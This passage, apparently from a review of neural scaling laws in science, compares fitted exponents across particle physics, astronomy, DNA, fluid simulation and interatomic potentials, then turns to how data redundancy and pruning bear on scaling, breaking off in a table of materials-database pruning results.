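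The researchers fine-tuned 141 models on two other jet datasets, and those with lower pretraining loss generally became better taggers. When set to keep half of the top-quark jets, the 16-million-parameter model misclassified one ordinary jet in 616, and the 397-million-parameter model one in 651. This is a fairly easy test of whether lower loss makes a model more useful, because the pretraining task was also jet classification, and its labels already covered top quarks, light quarks and gluons.

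### One dataset, two recipes

Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues trained transformers of 12 sizes on JetClass, the dataset that Vigl and colleagues used. Without pretraining, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.52, close to the result for text. The exponents of Vigl and colleagues imply C^0.33 for the same jets and a similar architecture. The gap is nearly as wide as the one between the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. Either of two differences in training might explain it. The learning rates differed by a factor of ten, and Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues took losses from partway through long runs, while Vigl and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset size.

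They also pretrained the models on different mixtures of jets, each with the same number of jets (about 26 million), before training them on JetClass. Pretraining on ordinary jets alone left the growth rate at C^0.53. Adding jets from the decays of hypothetical heavy particles lowered it to C^0.22, so most new compute should go to data. The added jets were more varied but also more like the jets in the final task, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

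### Generating jets

The task most like language modeling shows the weakest scaling. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* describes a transformer that predicts the particles of a jet one after another, trained on about 180 million jets that the CMS experiment recorded in real collisions. As model size grew more than a thousandfold, the loss followed a clean power law with an exponent of 0.43, but the smallest models had already achieved almost all of the learning.

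*Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* measures how much a model can learn with a "learnable window", the gap between the loss of a uniform guess and the lowest loss predicted by the fitted scaling law. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of 10.4 nats. The fitted floor is 7.2 nats, so the window is 3.2 nats. For text with a similar vocabulary, the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a window of 8.7 nats. The loss of the smallest jet model, which has 25,000 parameters, had already fallen 98.4 percent of the way from the uniform guess to the floor.

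The data exponent of 0.74 is much less certain because it depends mainly on the smallest dataset. The curve was nearly flat above about 35 million distinct tokens. The best model size for a given amount of compute was also hard to identify, because many sizes performed about equally well. The paper estimates that the best size grows with compute as C^0.92, but treats that number with caution. It would mean using nearly all additional compute to increase the number of parameters, the opposite of the advice for taggers.

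Several things could explain the small range of the generation loss. Jet formation is partly random because of quantum mechanics. The model received particles in order of momentum, which is not the order in which they form. The vocabulary may also be finer than the detector's resolution. Taggers, though, keep improving with scale on many of the same kinds of jets, perhaps because they depend on rare features that barely affect a generator's average loss. They also had richer inputs, so the two aren't directly comparable. Within its small range, a lower generation loss still brought the mass and other overall properties of the generated jets closer to those of real ones.

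### A case where the dimension is known

The manifold account predicts an exponent of at least about 4/d, but d is unknown for most data. It is known before training for scattering amplitudes, the calculated quantities that determine how likely a particle reaction is, because a reaction with n outgoing particles has 3n − 4 degrees of freedom. Three outgoing particles give d = 5 and a predicted minimum exponent of about 0.8, and five give d = 11 and a minimum of about 0.36. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce these amplitudes. The amplitudes contain almost no noise, so the loss floor is close to zero.

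Bahl and colleagues found that the number of particles did bound the scaling across many reactions. The last hidden layer of the trained networks also had the dimension that the physics predicts. These results support the manifold account better than the image and text results do, since researchers had to estimate d from the networks themselves for images and text. But Bahl and colleagues varied one resource at a time, so their study gives no joint fit.

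### Stars and galaxies

Some of the fastest improvement is on data from another simulator. In *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra*, Różański and Ting (2025) trained transformers to reproduce the calculated spectrum of a star from its temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition. With ten times the compute, the best allocation used 2.5 times as many spectra and a model 3.8 times as large, and the mean squared error fell by a factor of seven. For text, the fit of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that ten times the compute reduces the loss above the floor by a factor of only 1.4. The two results use different measures of error, and the calculated spectra also have no measurement noise to obscure the remaining structure.

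For stellar spectra, the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.58, and the error falls as C^−0.85. At the best model size for each compute budget, the error is therefore roughly proportional to N^−1.5. The model takes 100 stellar properties as input, and the manifold formula with d = 100 gives a minimum exponent of 0.04, which is much smaller. One possible reason is that each chemical element mostly affects its own spectral lines. A network could then learn many simple functions separately, as in Sharma and Kaplan's experiment with a sum of two functions.

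Results for galaxy images are more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images*, Walmsley, Bowles and colleagues (2024) trained models on 840,000 images with more than 100 million annotations by volunteers. Adding labeled images improved performance as a power law for every architecture and task. Adding parameters helped only on some tasks, usually those where the volunteers' judgments were more subjective. Larger models brought only modest gains when adapted to new tasks. Walmsley and colleagues suggest that scientists with unusual images may do better to train models further on images from their own field and then label examples for their specific task.

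AstroPT is closer in design to a language model. It learns by predicting the next 16-by-16-pixel patch of a galaxy image (*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, 2025). For the Euclid space telescope, astronomers trained one version on visible-light images, another on visible and infrared images, and a third that also included each galaxy's brightness across a range of wavelengths. Comparing these versions tests the value of new kinds of measurement, not the effect of scale. Różański and Ting cite earlier scaling studies of galaxy images and of stars' changing brightness, but say that such work often lacked a systematic way to adjust training settings as models grew. A badly chosen learning rate can make performance appear to level off in larger models.

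Ting also co-wrote *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (Zhao and Ting, August 2026), a review that is much more cautious about scale. Zhao and Ting warn that astronomy is usually short of data, so a model that relies on size alone is likely to stop improving. New telescopes will record billions of objects, but reliable labels exist for only a small and often biased fraction of them, and the sky and the number of telescopes limit how many observations anyone can make. Simulations can add examples, but realistic ones take a lot of computation and never match the instrument exactly. The spectrum study avoids this problem because its goal is to imitate the simulator. Zhao and Ting conclude that when data are the limiting factor, a suitable architecture and training task matter more than scale.

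### DNA

DNA seems to be the scientific data most similar to text, since it is a long string of letters from a fixed alphabet. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced an alternative to the transformer, included an early scaling test on the human genome. The test varied model size and sequence length, but not the amount of data. At a fixed model size, Mamba's predictions improved with longer sequences, while those of the comparison models did not. The training set had about 4.5 billion letters, but one copy of the human genome has only about 3.1 billion. Some stretches must therefore appear more than once, so even for DNA, D is not simply the amount of unique data.

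A more recent model, *dnaHNet* (2026), learns to group DNA letters into longer units, so its main network processes a shorter sequence. StripedHyena2, the architecture of the Evo 2 DNA model, would need 3.75 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the gap widened as compute grew. Hestness and colleagues had found that better architectures lower the loss curve without making it steeper, but the widening gap suggests that this doesn't always hold for DNA.

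The best balance between parameters and data also differed. At the same compute, *dnaHNet* did best with 140 billion training letters and the alternative with 68 billion. This is probably because *dnaHNet* compresses its input, so its main network doesn't do a full set of operations for each letter, and C ≈ 6ND is inaccurate if D counts letters. A rule such as 20 tokens per parameter therefore doesn't carry over between two architectures for DNA, let alone from text to DNA.

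### Simulated fluids

*Fluid Intelligence* predicts that scaling laws like those for text will emerge in fluid dynamics, and there is some evidence for this. *Training Transformers for Mesh-Based Simulations* (2025) describes models of many sizes trained at six compute budgets on simulated flow through an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The best model size for each budget followed a power law much like the one for text. The paper also compares this result with those of Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues, and suggests that the exponent shrinks as models get larger. That inference is doubtful, because the two earlier results differ mostly because of their methods.

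*PDEformer-1* (2024) covers simpler, one-dimensional equations, with four models of 3.6 to 58 million parameters. Test error fell as a power of the number of training examples when the number of epochs was fixed. But ten times the data then also means ten times the training steps, so the curve combines the benefits of more examples and longer training.

In *Self-supervised Pretraining for Partial Differential Equations* (2024), the trend of larger models performing better did not hold for the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern ordinary fluids, possibly because the larger models overfitted. More data helped for some equations. *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (2026) provides a theoretical upper bound on the error of these networks. In tests on two standard wave equations, the relationship between error and the amount of data depended on the dimension of the inputs in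 the way the theory predicts.

### How the fits compare

The table gives approximate ranges. A dash marks a missing value. The range of N for Vigl and colleagues is estimated from the widths of their networks.

| Study and data | N | D | Fitted result | N and D varied independently? | Where the curve bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batson and Kahn, jet classification | fixed | up to 10^6 distinct jets | β = 0.04 to 0.11 | no, D only | 2×10^5 jets, for neural networks |
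| Vigl and colleagues, jet classification | 10^3 to 10^7 | up to 10^8 distinct jets | α = 0.44, β = 0.22 | yes | nears a floor of 0.32 |
| ATLAS, jet classification | up to 3×10^9 | up to 8×10^9 distinct jets | α = 0.68, β = 0.07 | yes | no bend seen |
| Uslu, Nachman and Ré, jet classification | 4×10^5 to 4×10^8 | 10^7 to 3×10^9 jets processed | α = 0.23, β = 0.06 | yes | no bend seen |
| Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues, jet classification | 3×10^3 to 10^7 | up to 8×10^7 distinct jets | best N grows as C^0.52, or C^0.22 after varied pretraining | yes | – |
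| *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, real jets | 3×10^4 to 9×10^7 | 6×10^6 to 8×10^9 distinct tokens | α = 0.43, β = 0.74 | one at a time, then at equal compute | 4×10^7 tokens |
| Bahl and colleagues, scattering amplitudes | 10^2 to 10^6 | 10 to 10^6 distinct points | bounded by about 4/d | one at a time | when another resource is scarce |
| Różański and Ting, stellar spectra | – | – | best N grows as C^0.58 | yes | – |
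| Walmsley and colleagues, galaxy images | – | up to 8×10^5 distinct images | power law in D | – | larger N fails to help on some tasks |
| *Mamba*, human DNA | several sizes | 5×10^9 letters | – | no, D fixed | – |
| *dnaHNet*, DNA | – | about 10^11 letters | 3.75 times less compute than StripedHyena2 | compared at equal compute | – |
| *Training Transformers for Mesh-Based Simulations*, fluid flow | – | – | best N grows much as for text | yes | – |
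| *PDEformer-1*, one-dimensional equations | 4×10^6 to 6×10^7 | – | power law in D | partly, at fixed epochs | – |

Most of these studies support a power law between error and at least one resource, but they don't support a shared exponent. Even among the three joint fits for jet classification, α ranges from 0.23 to 0.68 and β from 0.06 to 0.22, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 for text.

The compute-optimal split between model size and data matches the one for text in only some cases. Optimal model size grows roughly as C^0.5, as it does for text, for jets without pretraining, for stellar spectra and apparently for fluid flow. The other fits for jet classification imply C^0.33, C^0.21 and, for ATLAS, C^0.09. If those fits are right, scaling up a jet tagger by the recipe for text would result in too many parameters and too few jets. The size of that error is uncertain because the two lowest figures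 depend on data exponents below 0.1, and a larger exponent with a higher loss floor can fit the data almost as well.

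## The view that each science has its own law

Some researchers accept that power laws appear in scientific data but think the physics of the problem and the design of the network set the exponents. For text, the usual view is still that a better architecture lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. A company can then choose an architecture in small experiments and scale it up. But if the architecture changes the slope, the network that performs best in a small experiment may be the wrong one to scale up.

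The main evidence comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on the same molecules and found that each had a different scaling slope.

### Predictions that rotate with the molecule

An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. The force on an atom follows from how the energy changes as the atom moves. Chemists can calculate both with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method, but the computing time grows roughly as the cube of the system's size. Networks trained on DFT results give similar answers much faster, so chemists can use them in simulations that need millions of steps.

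Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant if its predictions always follow this rule. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the molecule, g is a rotation and f gives the predicted forces. Designers build equivariant networks only from operations that preserve the rule, so it holds even before training, whereas an unconstrained network has to learn it from examples.

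All four networks that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared repeatedly pass information to each atom from its neighbors, but they describe geometry differently. The unconstrained network treats the arrow from one atom to another as three plain numbers, so nothing guarantees that its predictions rotate correctly. EGNN gives each atom a set of arrows that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses distances, as well as angles among up to four atoms, none of which change when the molecule rotates. eSEN uses higher-order tensors, which can describe finer angular patterns around an atom than arrows can.

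### Four slopes for one task

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used 34 million electrically neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a public collection of DFT results. They counted each atom as a token, for a total of about 920 million. They trained each network at 7 to 15 sizes, in a single pass through the data, and measured a loss that combines the errors in energy and forces. Their training method needs no preset learning rate schedule, so they could use losses from partway through a run without the distortion that Hoffmann and colleagues found in earlier work on text.

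The last column of the table follows from the exponents for N and D.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Exponent for C | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.2 to 79 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 | C^0.53 |
| EGNN | 0.2 to 63 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | C^0.50 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.3 to 8.3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 | C^0.49 |
| eSEN | 0.4 to 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 | C^0.48 |

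Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 28 percent for the unconstrained network, whose exponent is 0.14, and by 60 percent for eSEN, whose exponent is 0.40. To halve its loss, the unconstrained network needs well over 100 times the compute, while eSEN needs less than 6 times. The gap therefore widens with scale. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss is 1.3 times that of eSEN at 10^15 operations and 4.4 times at 10^17.

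The curves can also cross. GemNet-OC has a lower fitted loss than eSEN below about 10^16 operations and a higher one above that. A laboratory that compared the two only at small scale would have picked GemNet-OC, which improves more slowly.

Equivariant networks do more arithmetic per parameter, and much of it runs inefficiently on graphics processors, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also fitted the loss against hours of training on identical hardware. The slopes again steepened from the unconstrained network to the most elaborate one. The gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN remained when they trained on a more varied set of 4 million structures, including metal complexes, electrolytes and biomolecules.

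These exponents are easier to compare than many in other fields, because all the networks had the same data and each had a fitted floor close to zero. Such a floor is plausible here, since the labels come from a calculation and contain little noise. The weakest part is the range of sizes for eSEN, which covers only a factor of about eight. The 95 percent interval for eSEN's data exponent is 0.66 to 0.89, still far above the unconstrained network's interval of 0.30 to 0.37.

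Ngo and Ravanbakhsh credit the steeper slopes to symmetry and, among the symmetric networks, to richer geometric features. Judging by their results, the features seem to matter more. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation by design, yet their compute exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. The exponent for EGNN, the simplest of the three, is only 0.03 higher than for the unconstrained network. Increasing the maximum tensor order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also steepened its curve, although every version of eSEN is equally symmetric. Under the 4/d theory, symmetry can have only a small effect, except in very small molecules.

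Although the slopes differ widely, the best split of compute between model size (N) and data (D) is nearly the same for all four networks, and close to the split Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, because the exponents for N and D are nearly equal in each network. A chemist could therefore follow the advice for text models to increase parameters and data together, but could not use the text curve, or even another chemist's curve, to predict how much the loss would fall.

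### Teaching symmetry instead of building it in

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested three other ways for an unconstrained network to learn about rotation. In one, they also showed the network five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and added a penalty to the loss when its predictions did not match the rotated answers. The data exponent rose slightly and the parameter exponent fell, so the compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. Each training step also took six times as much compute, which shifted the whole curve toward higher compute.

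Another method left training unchanged and averaged the trained network's predictions over many rotated copies of a molecule. This lowered the loss slightly, but the benefit stopped growing at around 32 copies, and the exponent for N did not change.

In their third test, on scarce data, they trained the networks on 1 percent of the molecules, about 340,000, for 100 epochs, so the networks processed as many molecules in total as in the single pass. The unconstrained network's loss followed the usual power law at first, but after enough repetition the network overfitted and its loss stopped following the law. When they rotated the molecules randomly during training (a form of data augmentation), the loss again followed a power law, with the same exponent as in the single pass, 0.14, and almost the same coefficient. eSEN's loss followed the same law as in its own single pass, and its lead over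 the unconstrained network continued to grow.

In a single pass, a larger D means both more distinct molecules and more training steps, so the data exponents in the table may combine the two effects. If 340,000 molecules repeated 100 times are as good as 34 million seen once, most of the improvement must come from the additional steps. The eSEN exponent of 0.75 is then a poor measure of the value of new molecules, at least for networks this small. Repetition may also work this well because the full dataset is so redundant that 1 percent of it covers most of the chemistry in the validation set.

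### The case against building symmetry in

The opposing argument draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, only for general methods with more compute to overtake them. In chemistry, the argument is that a large enough network will learn rotation by itself, and that the special operations in equivariant networks only slow it down. Supporters can point to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of protein structure, whose developers chose a non-equivariant architecture.

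The most careful experiment on this question used simulated collisions of rigid objects. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of very similar design. Each network received the shapes and positions of 3 to 10 objects at two moments and predicted their positions at the next. The researchers varied N and D independently at compute budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations and fitted the two-term law to each architecture.

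| Network | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Exponent for C | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 | C^0.29 |
| Equivariant transformer | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 | C^0.68 |

Both results are the reverse of what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found. The compute exponents are statistically indistinguishable, while the best splits are very different. The exponents for N and D are nearly swapped between the two architectures, which barely changes the compute exponent, αβ/(α+β). Equivariance still helped at every budget, cutting the loss to about half that of the standard transformer, but the advantage did not grow with compute. If anything, it shrank from a factor of about 2.3 to 1.8 on the fitted curves.

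Brehmer and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training examples at a fixed budget. The equivariant network's lead was much larger when examples were scarce. Applying random rotations and other symmetry operations to the standard transformer's training examples closed that gap after thousands of epochs.

The two studies may disagree because they changed different things. Brehmer and colleagues kept the architectures as similar as they could, so they came closer to isolating symmetry. The four chemistry networks also differ in depth and in how much angular detail they use. If the extra detail steepens the curve and symmetry mainly lowers it, both results could be right. But the tasks are also very different, and nobody has run the controlled comparison on molecules. The collision study also counted idealized operations. Two runs with the same count could differ tenfold in training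 time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

Some symmetries are much easier to learn than others. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many rotated or reordered copies of a structure a network would need in training. It assumes that energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). An atom 4 ångströms from the center can rotate to any point on a sphere with a surface area of about 200 square ångströms, which divides into about 20,000 patches 0.1 ångström across. A large dataset can supply this many orientations. But a network that treated 30 neighboring atoms as an ordered list would need 30! orderings, or about 10^32. Nearly all modern networks, including those described as unconstrained, are therefore designed so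 that the order of the atoms doesn't affect the result.

Bigi and colleagues trained an unconstrained network with 730 million parameters on three large materials datasets. On Matbench Discovery, a test of whether a model can identify stable crystals, it scored 0.924 on the main accuracy measure, against eSEN's 0.925. It also had the smallest error of the five leading open models in predicting heat conduction by vibrating atoms. It needed more passes through the data than symmetric models typically do, presumably because it had to learn the symmetry first.

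The unconstrained model also had a practical drawback. In a perfectly symmetric crystal the forces on each atom cancel, so an equivariant model leaves the atoms where they are, but the unconstrained model makes small errors that can push them out of place. When Bigi and colleagues used it to find stable arrangements for about 257,000 crystals, only 70 percent kept their original symmetry by the standard tolerance. The share was 88 percent with a looser tolerance, and the changes seldom affected the predicted physical properties.

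A standard transformer can also work, although the loss of the one Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested stopped improving almost immediately. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained transformers on 4 million varied structures from OMol25, rotating them randomly throughout. The models first learned to predict rounded values of positions, energies and forces one at a time, as a language model predicts words, and then trained on the exact values. The loss followed a power law up to a billion parameters with no sign of saturation, and a law fitted to models of 5 to 90 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of a 306-million-parameter model. The trained model had nearly learned rotational symmetry. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity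 above 0.99, where 1 would be perfect.

At roughly equal training compute, the billion-parameter transformer had a smaller energy error than a 6-million-parameter eSEN (118 against 130 meV) but a larger force error (18.4 against 13.0 meV per ångström). It was also faster, taking 17 milliseconds for a 100-atom system compared with 26 for eSEN, because graphics processors handle a transformer's operations well.

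These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap always widens. The budget was around 10^20 operations. If the curves of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh held that far, the unconstrained network's loss would be nearly 27 times that of eSEN. The comparison isn't exact, because the data and the loss differ, and a 6-million-parameter eSEN is probably too small to be the best one for that budget. Still, an exponent of 0.14 seems specific to one unconstrained network and its training method. But neither Bigi and colleagues nor Kreiman and colleagues fitted matching curves for an equivariant network, so their results can't show which kind of network improves faster.

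### Materials and larger atomic models

The results for crystals at first appear to support Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared a standard transformer with EquiformerV2, an equivariant network, on Open Materials 2024, a collection of 118 million DFT results for inorganic materials. Ten times as much data reduced the loss by 43 percent for EquiformerV2 (an exponent of 0.242) and by 11 percent for the transformer (0.052). The exponents for the number of parameters, N, were 0.383 for EquiformerV2 and 0.120 for the transformer. For compute, they could fit a curve only to EquiformerV2, with an exponent of 0.339.

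The transformer's exponents are not very informative, because most of the transformers had hardly learned anything. Their loss stuck at about 40, the value a model gets by predicting zero force on every atom. Some did better, but only above 10^15 operations, and the best reached a loss of about 25, compared with 3 for EquiformerV2. The experiments were also small, with at most about 300,000 materials and up to 50 epochs. Trikha and colleagues labeled each atom with its place in the list, so the transformer also had to learn that the order of atoms is irrelevant. The study shows that a standard transformer is a poor choice for a small materials dataset, but not how a well-trained one would scale.

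Symmetric networks don't always follow a power law either. In *Pushing the Limits of All-Atom Geometric Graph Neural Networks*, Pengmei, Shen and colleagues (2024) pretrained two such networks to predict random shifts in atoms' positions. The loss did not follow a power law. Performance on quantum-chemical properties also did not improve predictably with scale, which the team attributes partly to noisy labels. The training task and the quality of the labels may therefore matter as much as the architecture.

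The largest study of equivariant models is Meta's *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025), which combined five datasets covering molecules, materials and catalysts, with about 500 million structures in total. Its models are based on eSEN. To make them larger without making them slower, the researchers gave them several sets of weights and a rule for blending them according to the elements present, the electric charge and the type of calculation. These inputs stay fixed during a simulation, so the weights need to be blended only once. The medium model has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any given structure.

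Wood and colleagues compared models at equal compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for text. At the best size for each compute budget, a blended model needed about 2.5 times fewer active parameters than an ordinary one to reach the same loss. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that, for the ordinary models, the best size grew faster than the best amount of data. In their own experiments with eSEN, the two grew at nearly the same rate. The best split of compute between model size and data may therefore depend on the mixture of data, even when the architecture is almost the same.

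In March 2026 Meta added results for a new small model with 290 million parameters, of which 6 million are active. On molecules whose compositions were absent from the training data, its energy error was 44 meV, close to the 43 meV that the researchers consider accurate enough for practical use. The previous small model, with as many active parameters but about half the total, had an error of 74 meV. The medium model's error was 60 meV, though it still predicted forces better than the new small model. For models like these, N could mean either total or active parameters, and the choice would affect the fitted exponent.

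## The view that variety of data matters more than volume

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's best network did about as well when trained on 1 percent of the molecules, repeated 100 times, as on all of them, so much of the dataset may have been redundant. Many researchers who work with proteins, cells and materials think this is typical of scientific data. Databases in these fields grew as people worked through lists of chemical combinations or sequenced whatever organisms interested them, so they contain many near-copies, and the number of entries overstates how much a model can learn from them. If such redundancy is typical, laboratories should spend money on unfamiliar cases before collecting more of the familiar ones.

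A dataset can be both redundant (its items largely repeat each other) and diverse (it covers a wide range of distinct cases). For example, it could cover every known protein family and still hold a thousand near-copies of each protein. Removing the copies would make it much smaller without making it less diverse.

### How many independent samples a dataset is worth

The effective sample size is a standard statistical measure of redundancy. *Effective Sample Size* (2014), a post on a mathematics blog, defines it for an estimate of a population average as the variance of a single individual divided by the variance of the estimate. With n independent individuals, the variance of their average is 1/n of the individual variance, so the effective sample size is n. If the individuals are almost identical, averaging them hardly reduces the variance, so the effective sample size is little more than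 1.

Suppose every pair of samples has the same correlation ρ, and each sample has variance σ². The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which gives

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Zhao and Ren used this formula. Its value cannot exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand measurements with ρ = 0.1 were worth only about 10 independent ones in their example. The first 100 are already worth 9.2.

Real data usually come in clusters. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on experiments with heart muscle cells, applies the same correction to n animals with m cells from each. The effective sample size is nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between cells from the same animal. With 10 animals, 20 cells from each and ρ = 0.5, the 200 cells are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Adding more cells from the same animals cannot raise the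 effective sample size above 20. It would be about 36 if the 200 cells came from 20 animals, and 200 if each came from a different animal.

In evolutionary biology, the clusters are lineages. *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025), from the biotechnology company Arcadia Science, cites a 1985 example from the biologist Joseph Felsenstein. If 200 species descend from two ancestors, and each ancestor's 100 descendants are identical, a comparison of all 200 has an effective sample size of two. Real families are seldom so extreme. Arcadia Science used an index that ecologists use to measure biodiversity to estimate the effective number of sequences in vertebrate protein families. On average, the effective number was 41% of the actual number, so a typical family of 1,000 proteins would have an effective size of about 410.

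Redundancy of that kind doesn't necessarily change a scaling exponent. If the effective data are always 41 percent of D, the data penalty B/D^β has a larger coefficient but the same exponent. The exponent falls if the effective share shrinks as the dataset grows. For example, if effective data grow as the square root of D, the exponent is half as large. If new samples come only from clusters the dataset already covers, the effective size approaches a limit, and adding more eventually stops helping. A single redundancy figure for a finished dataset doesn't show which of these cases applies.

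The formula is also only an analogy for training loss, because it concerns the estimate of an average, while a network learns a whole function. Data that are redundant for one purpose may be informative for another. For example, twenty cells from one rat give a poor estimate of the average rat but a fairly good estimate of how cells differ within a rat. The formula also does not account for how much training a network needs to learn from its data. An exact copy has a correlation of 1 with the original, so a second pass over the same data should add nothing, yet Vigl and colleagues got better results from a fixed set of jets by training on it repeatedly.

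### Which species the protein databases cover

In an earlier study, *The known protein universe is phylogenetically biased* (2024), Arcadia Science examined the 214 million proteins in the AlphaFold database, a public collection of predicted structures. A few species contribute orders of magnitude more proteins than the rest. Of the 77 phyla (major branches of life) in the study's evolutionary tree, 18 were fully covered and 25 had no proteins in the database. The real gaps are probably wider, since the tree included only 26 bacterial phyla and more than 1,300 may exist. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads DNA directly from soil or seawater, is one way to fill them.

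A separate clustering of the same 214 million proteins by structure produced about 2.3 million groups, averaging 93 proteins each. Either the number of proteins or the number of groups could serve as D.

This imbalance affects what models learn. Biologists often treat the likelihood that a protein language model assigns to a sequence as a sign of how well the protein works. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that likelihoods are systematically higher for some species, regardless of the protein. According to a summary by the research group Valence Labs, species explained 26 to 69 percent of the variance in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for protein type.

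Ding and Steinhardt traced much of the bias to the unequal number of sequences per species. A species also benefits from data on its relatives, so they computed an effective count that adds sequences from other species, discounted by the time since the two species last shared an ancestor. For the mouse, a rat sequence therefore counts more than a yeast sequence. The effective counts explained substantially more of the bias than the raw counts did.

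The bias can mislead protein designers. Organisms from hot springs have heat-resistant proteins, but these organisms are rare in the databases. A designer who changes one of their proteins to raise its likelihood may make it more like the proteins of species common in the databases, and it may lose its heat resistance.

A larger model or dataset doesn't necessarily remove this problem. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) lists redundancy and the overrepresentation of certain families and species among the difficulties of biological data, and notes that more data eases only some of them. *Beyond Nativeness* found that the ESM family of protein models represents viral proteins less well than cellular ones, and that scaling narrows the gap unevenly across viral families.

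Still, correcting for imbalanced data doesn't always require new data. In *From Likelihood to Fitness*, Pugh and colleagues (2025) adjusted the predictions of existing protein models for evolutionary and sampling biases without retraining them. Before the adjustment, increasing model size had stopped improving predictions of the effects of mutations. Afterward, the largest models were the most accurate. They had apparently learned something useful from the unbalanced data, but their raw likelihoods obscured it.

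### Pruning and the power law

Another way to measure redundancy is to remove data and see how performance changes. The best-known theory of this approach comes from *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), in which Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued that a slow power law is a sign of redundancy. If a tenfold increase in data barely reduces the error, most of the added examples must have contained little new information.

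If error falls as D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of data, removing 61 percent of the data at random raises error by only 10 percent. With an exponent of 0.05, removing 85 percent has the same effect. A finding that most of a dataset can be removed with little loss may therefore just reflect a small exponent. The argument for variety depends on whether a carefully selected subset does better than a random one of the same size.

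Sorscher and colleagues worked this out for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A teacher perceptron labels random points, and a student perceptron learns from them. The student's error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. By then the student has the boundary nearly right, and most new points lie far from it, so the student already classifies them correctly. Points close to the boundary are harder to classify and more informative.

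If the student trains only on the hardest points, its error can fall exponentially with the number it uses, but only if the fraction kept shrinks as the original pool grows. With a fixed fraction, such as the hardest fifth, the error drops quickly at first and then returns to the ordinary power law. When data are scarce, it is better to keep the easy points, which show roughly where the boundary lies, because the student can overfit to a handful of hard ones.

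Sorscher and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and found faster improvement than a power law on several image datasets. But their exponential curve plots error against the number of examples kept, and someone first has to collect the much larger pool from which those examples are selected. Collecting photographs from the web costs little. A biologist who has to run an experiment for every label gains much less, unless they can select the examples before measuring them.

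The method also depends on a good measure of difficulty. Most of the ten measures that Sorscher and colleagues compared worked poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting data by score generally fails when 30 percent or less of the data remains, the range where it would have to work to beat the power law.

### Materials databases with most of their entries removed

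The main evidence from materials science is *On the redundancy in large material datasets*, a 2023 study by Li, Persaud and colleagues. They used three public databases of DFT calculations, JARVIS, the Materials Project and OQMD, with between 53,000 and one million entries in the versions studied. They trained two kinds of decision-tree model (random forests and XGBoost) and a neural network, ALIGNN, to predict properties such as formation energy, which is the energy difference between a material and its separate elements, and band gap, which largely determines whether the material conducts electricity.

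Their pruning method works in rounds. In each round, they split the remaining training data at random, train a model on 80 percent, and use it to predict the other 20 percent. They then discard the materials in that 20 percent with the smallest prediction errors, since the model could predict them without having trained on them. They repeat this until only 5 percent of the original training data remains.

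Li and colleagues considered data redundant if removing them raised the error on held-out materials by at most 10 percent. The table shows roughly how much data each model needed from the older version of each database to stay within that limit.

| Property and database | Random forest | XGBoost | ALIGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, JARVIS | 13% | 20–30% | 55% |
| Formation energy, Materials Project | 17% | 20–30% | 40% |
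| Formation energy, OQMD | 17% | 20–30% | 30% |
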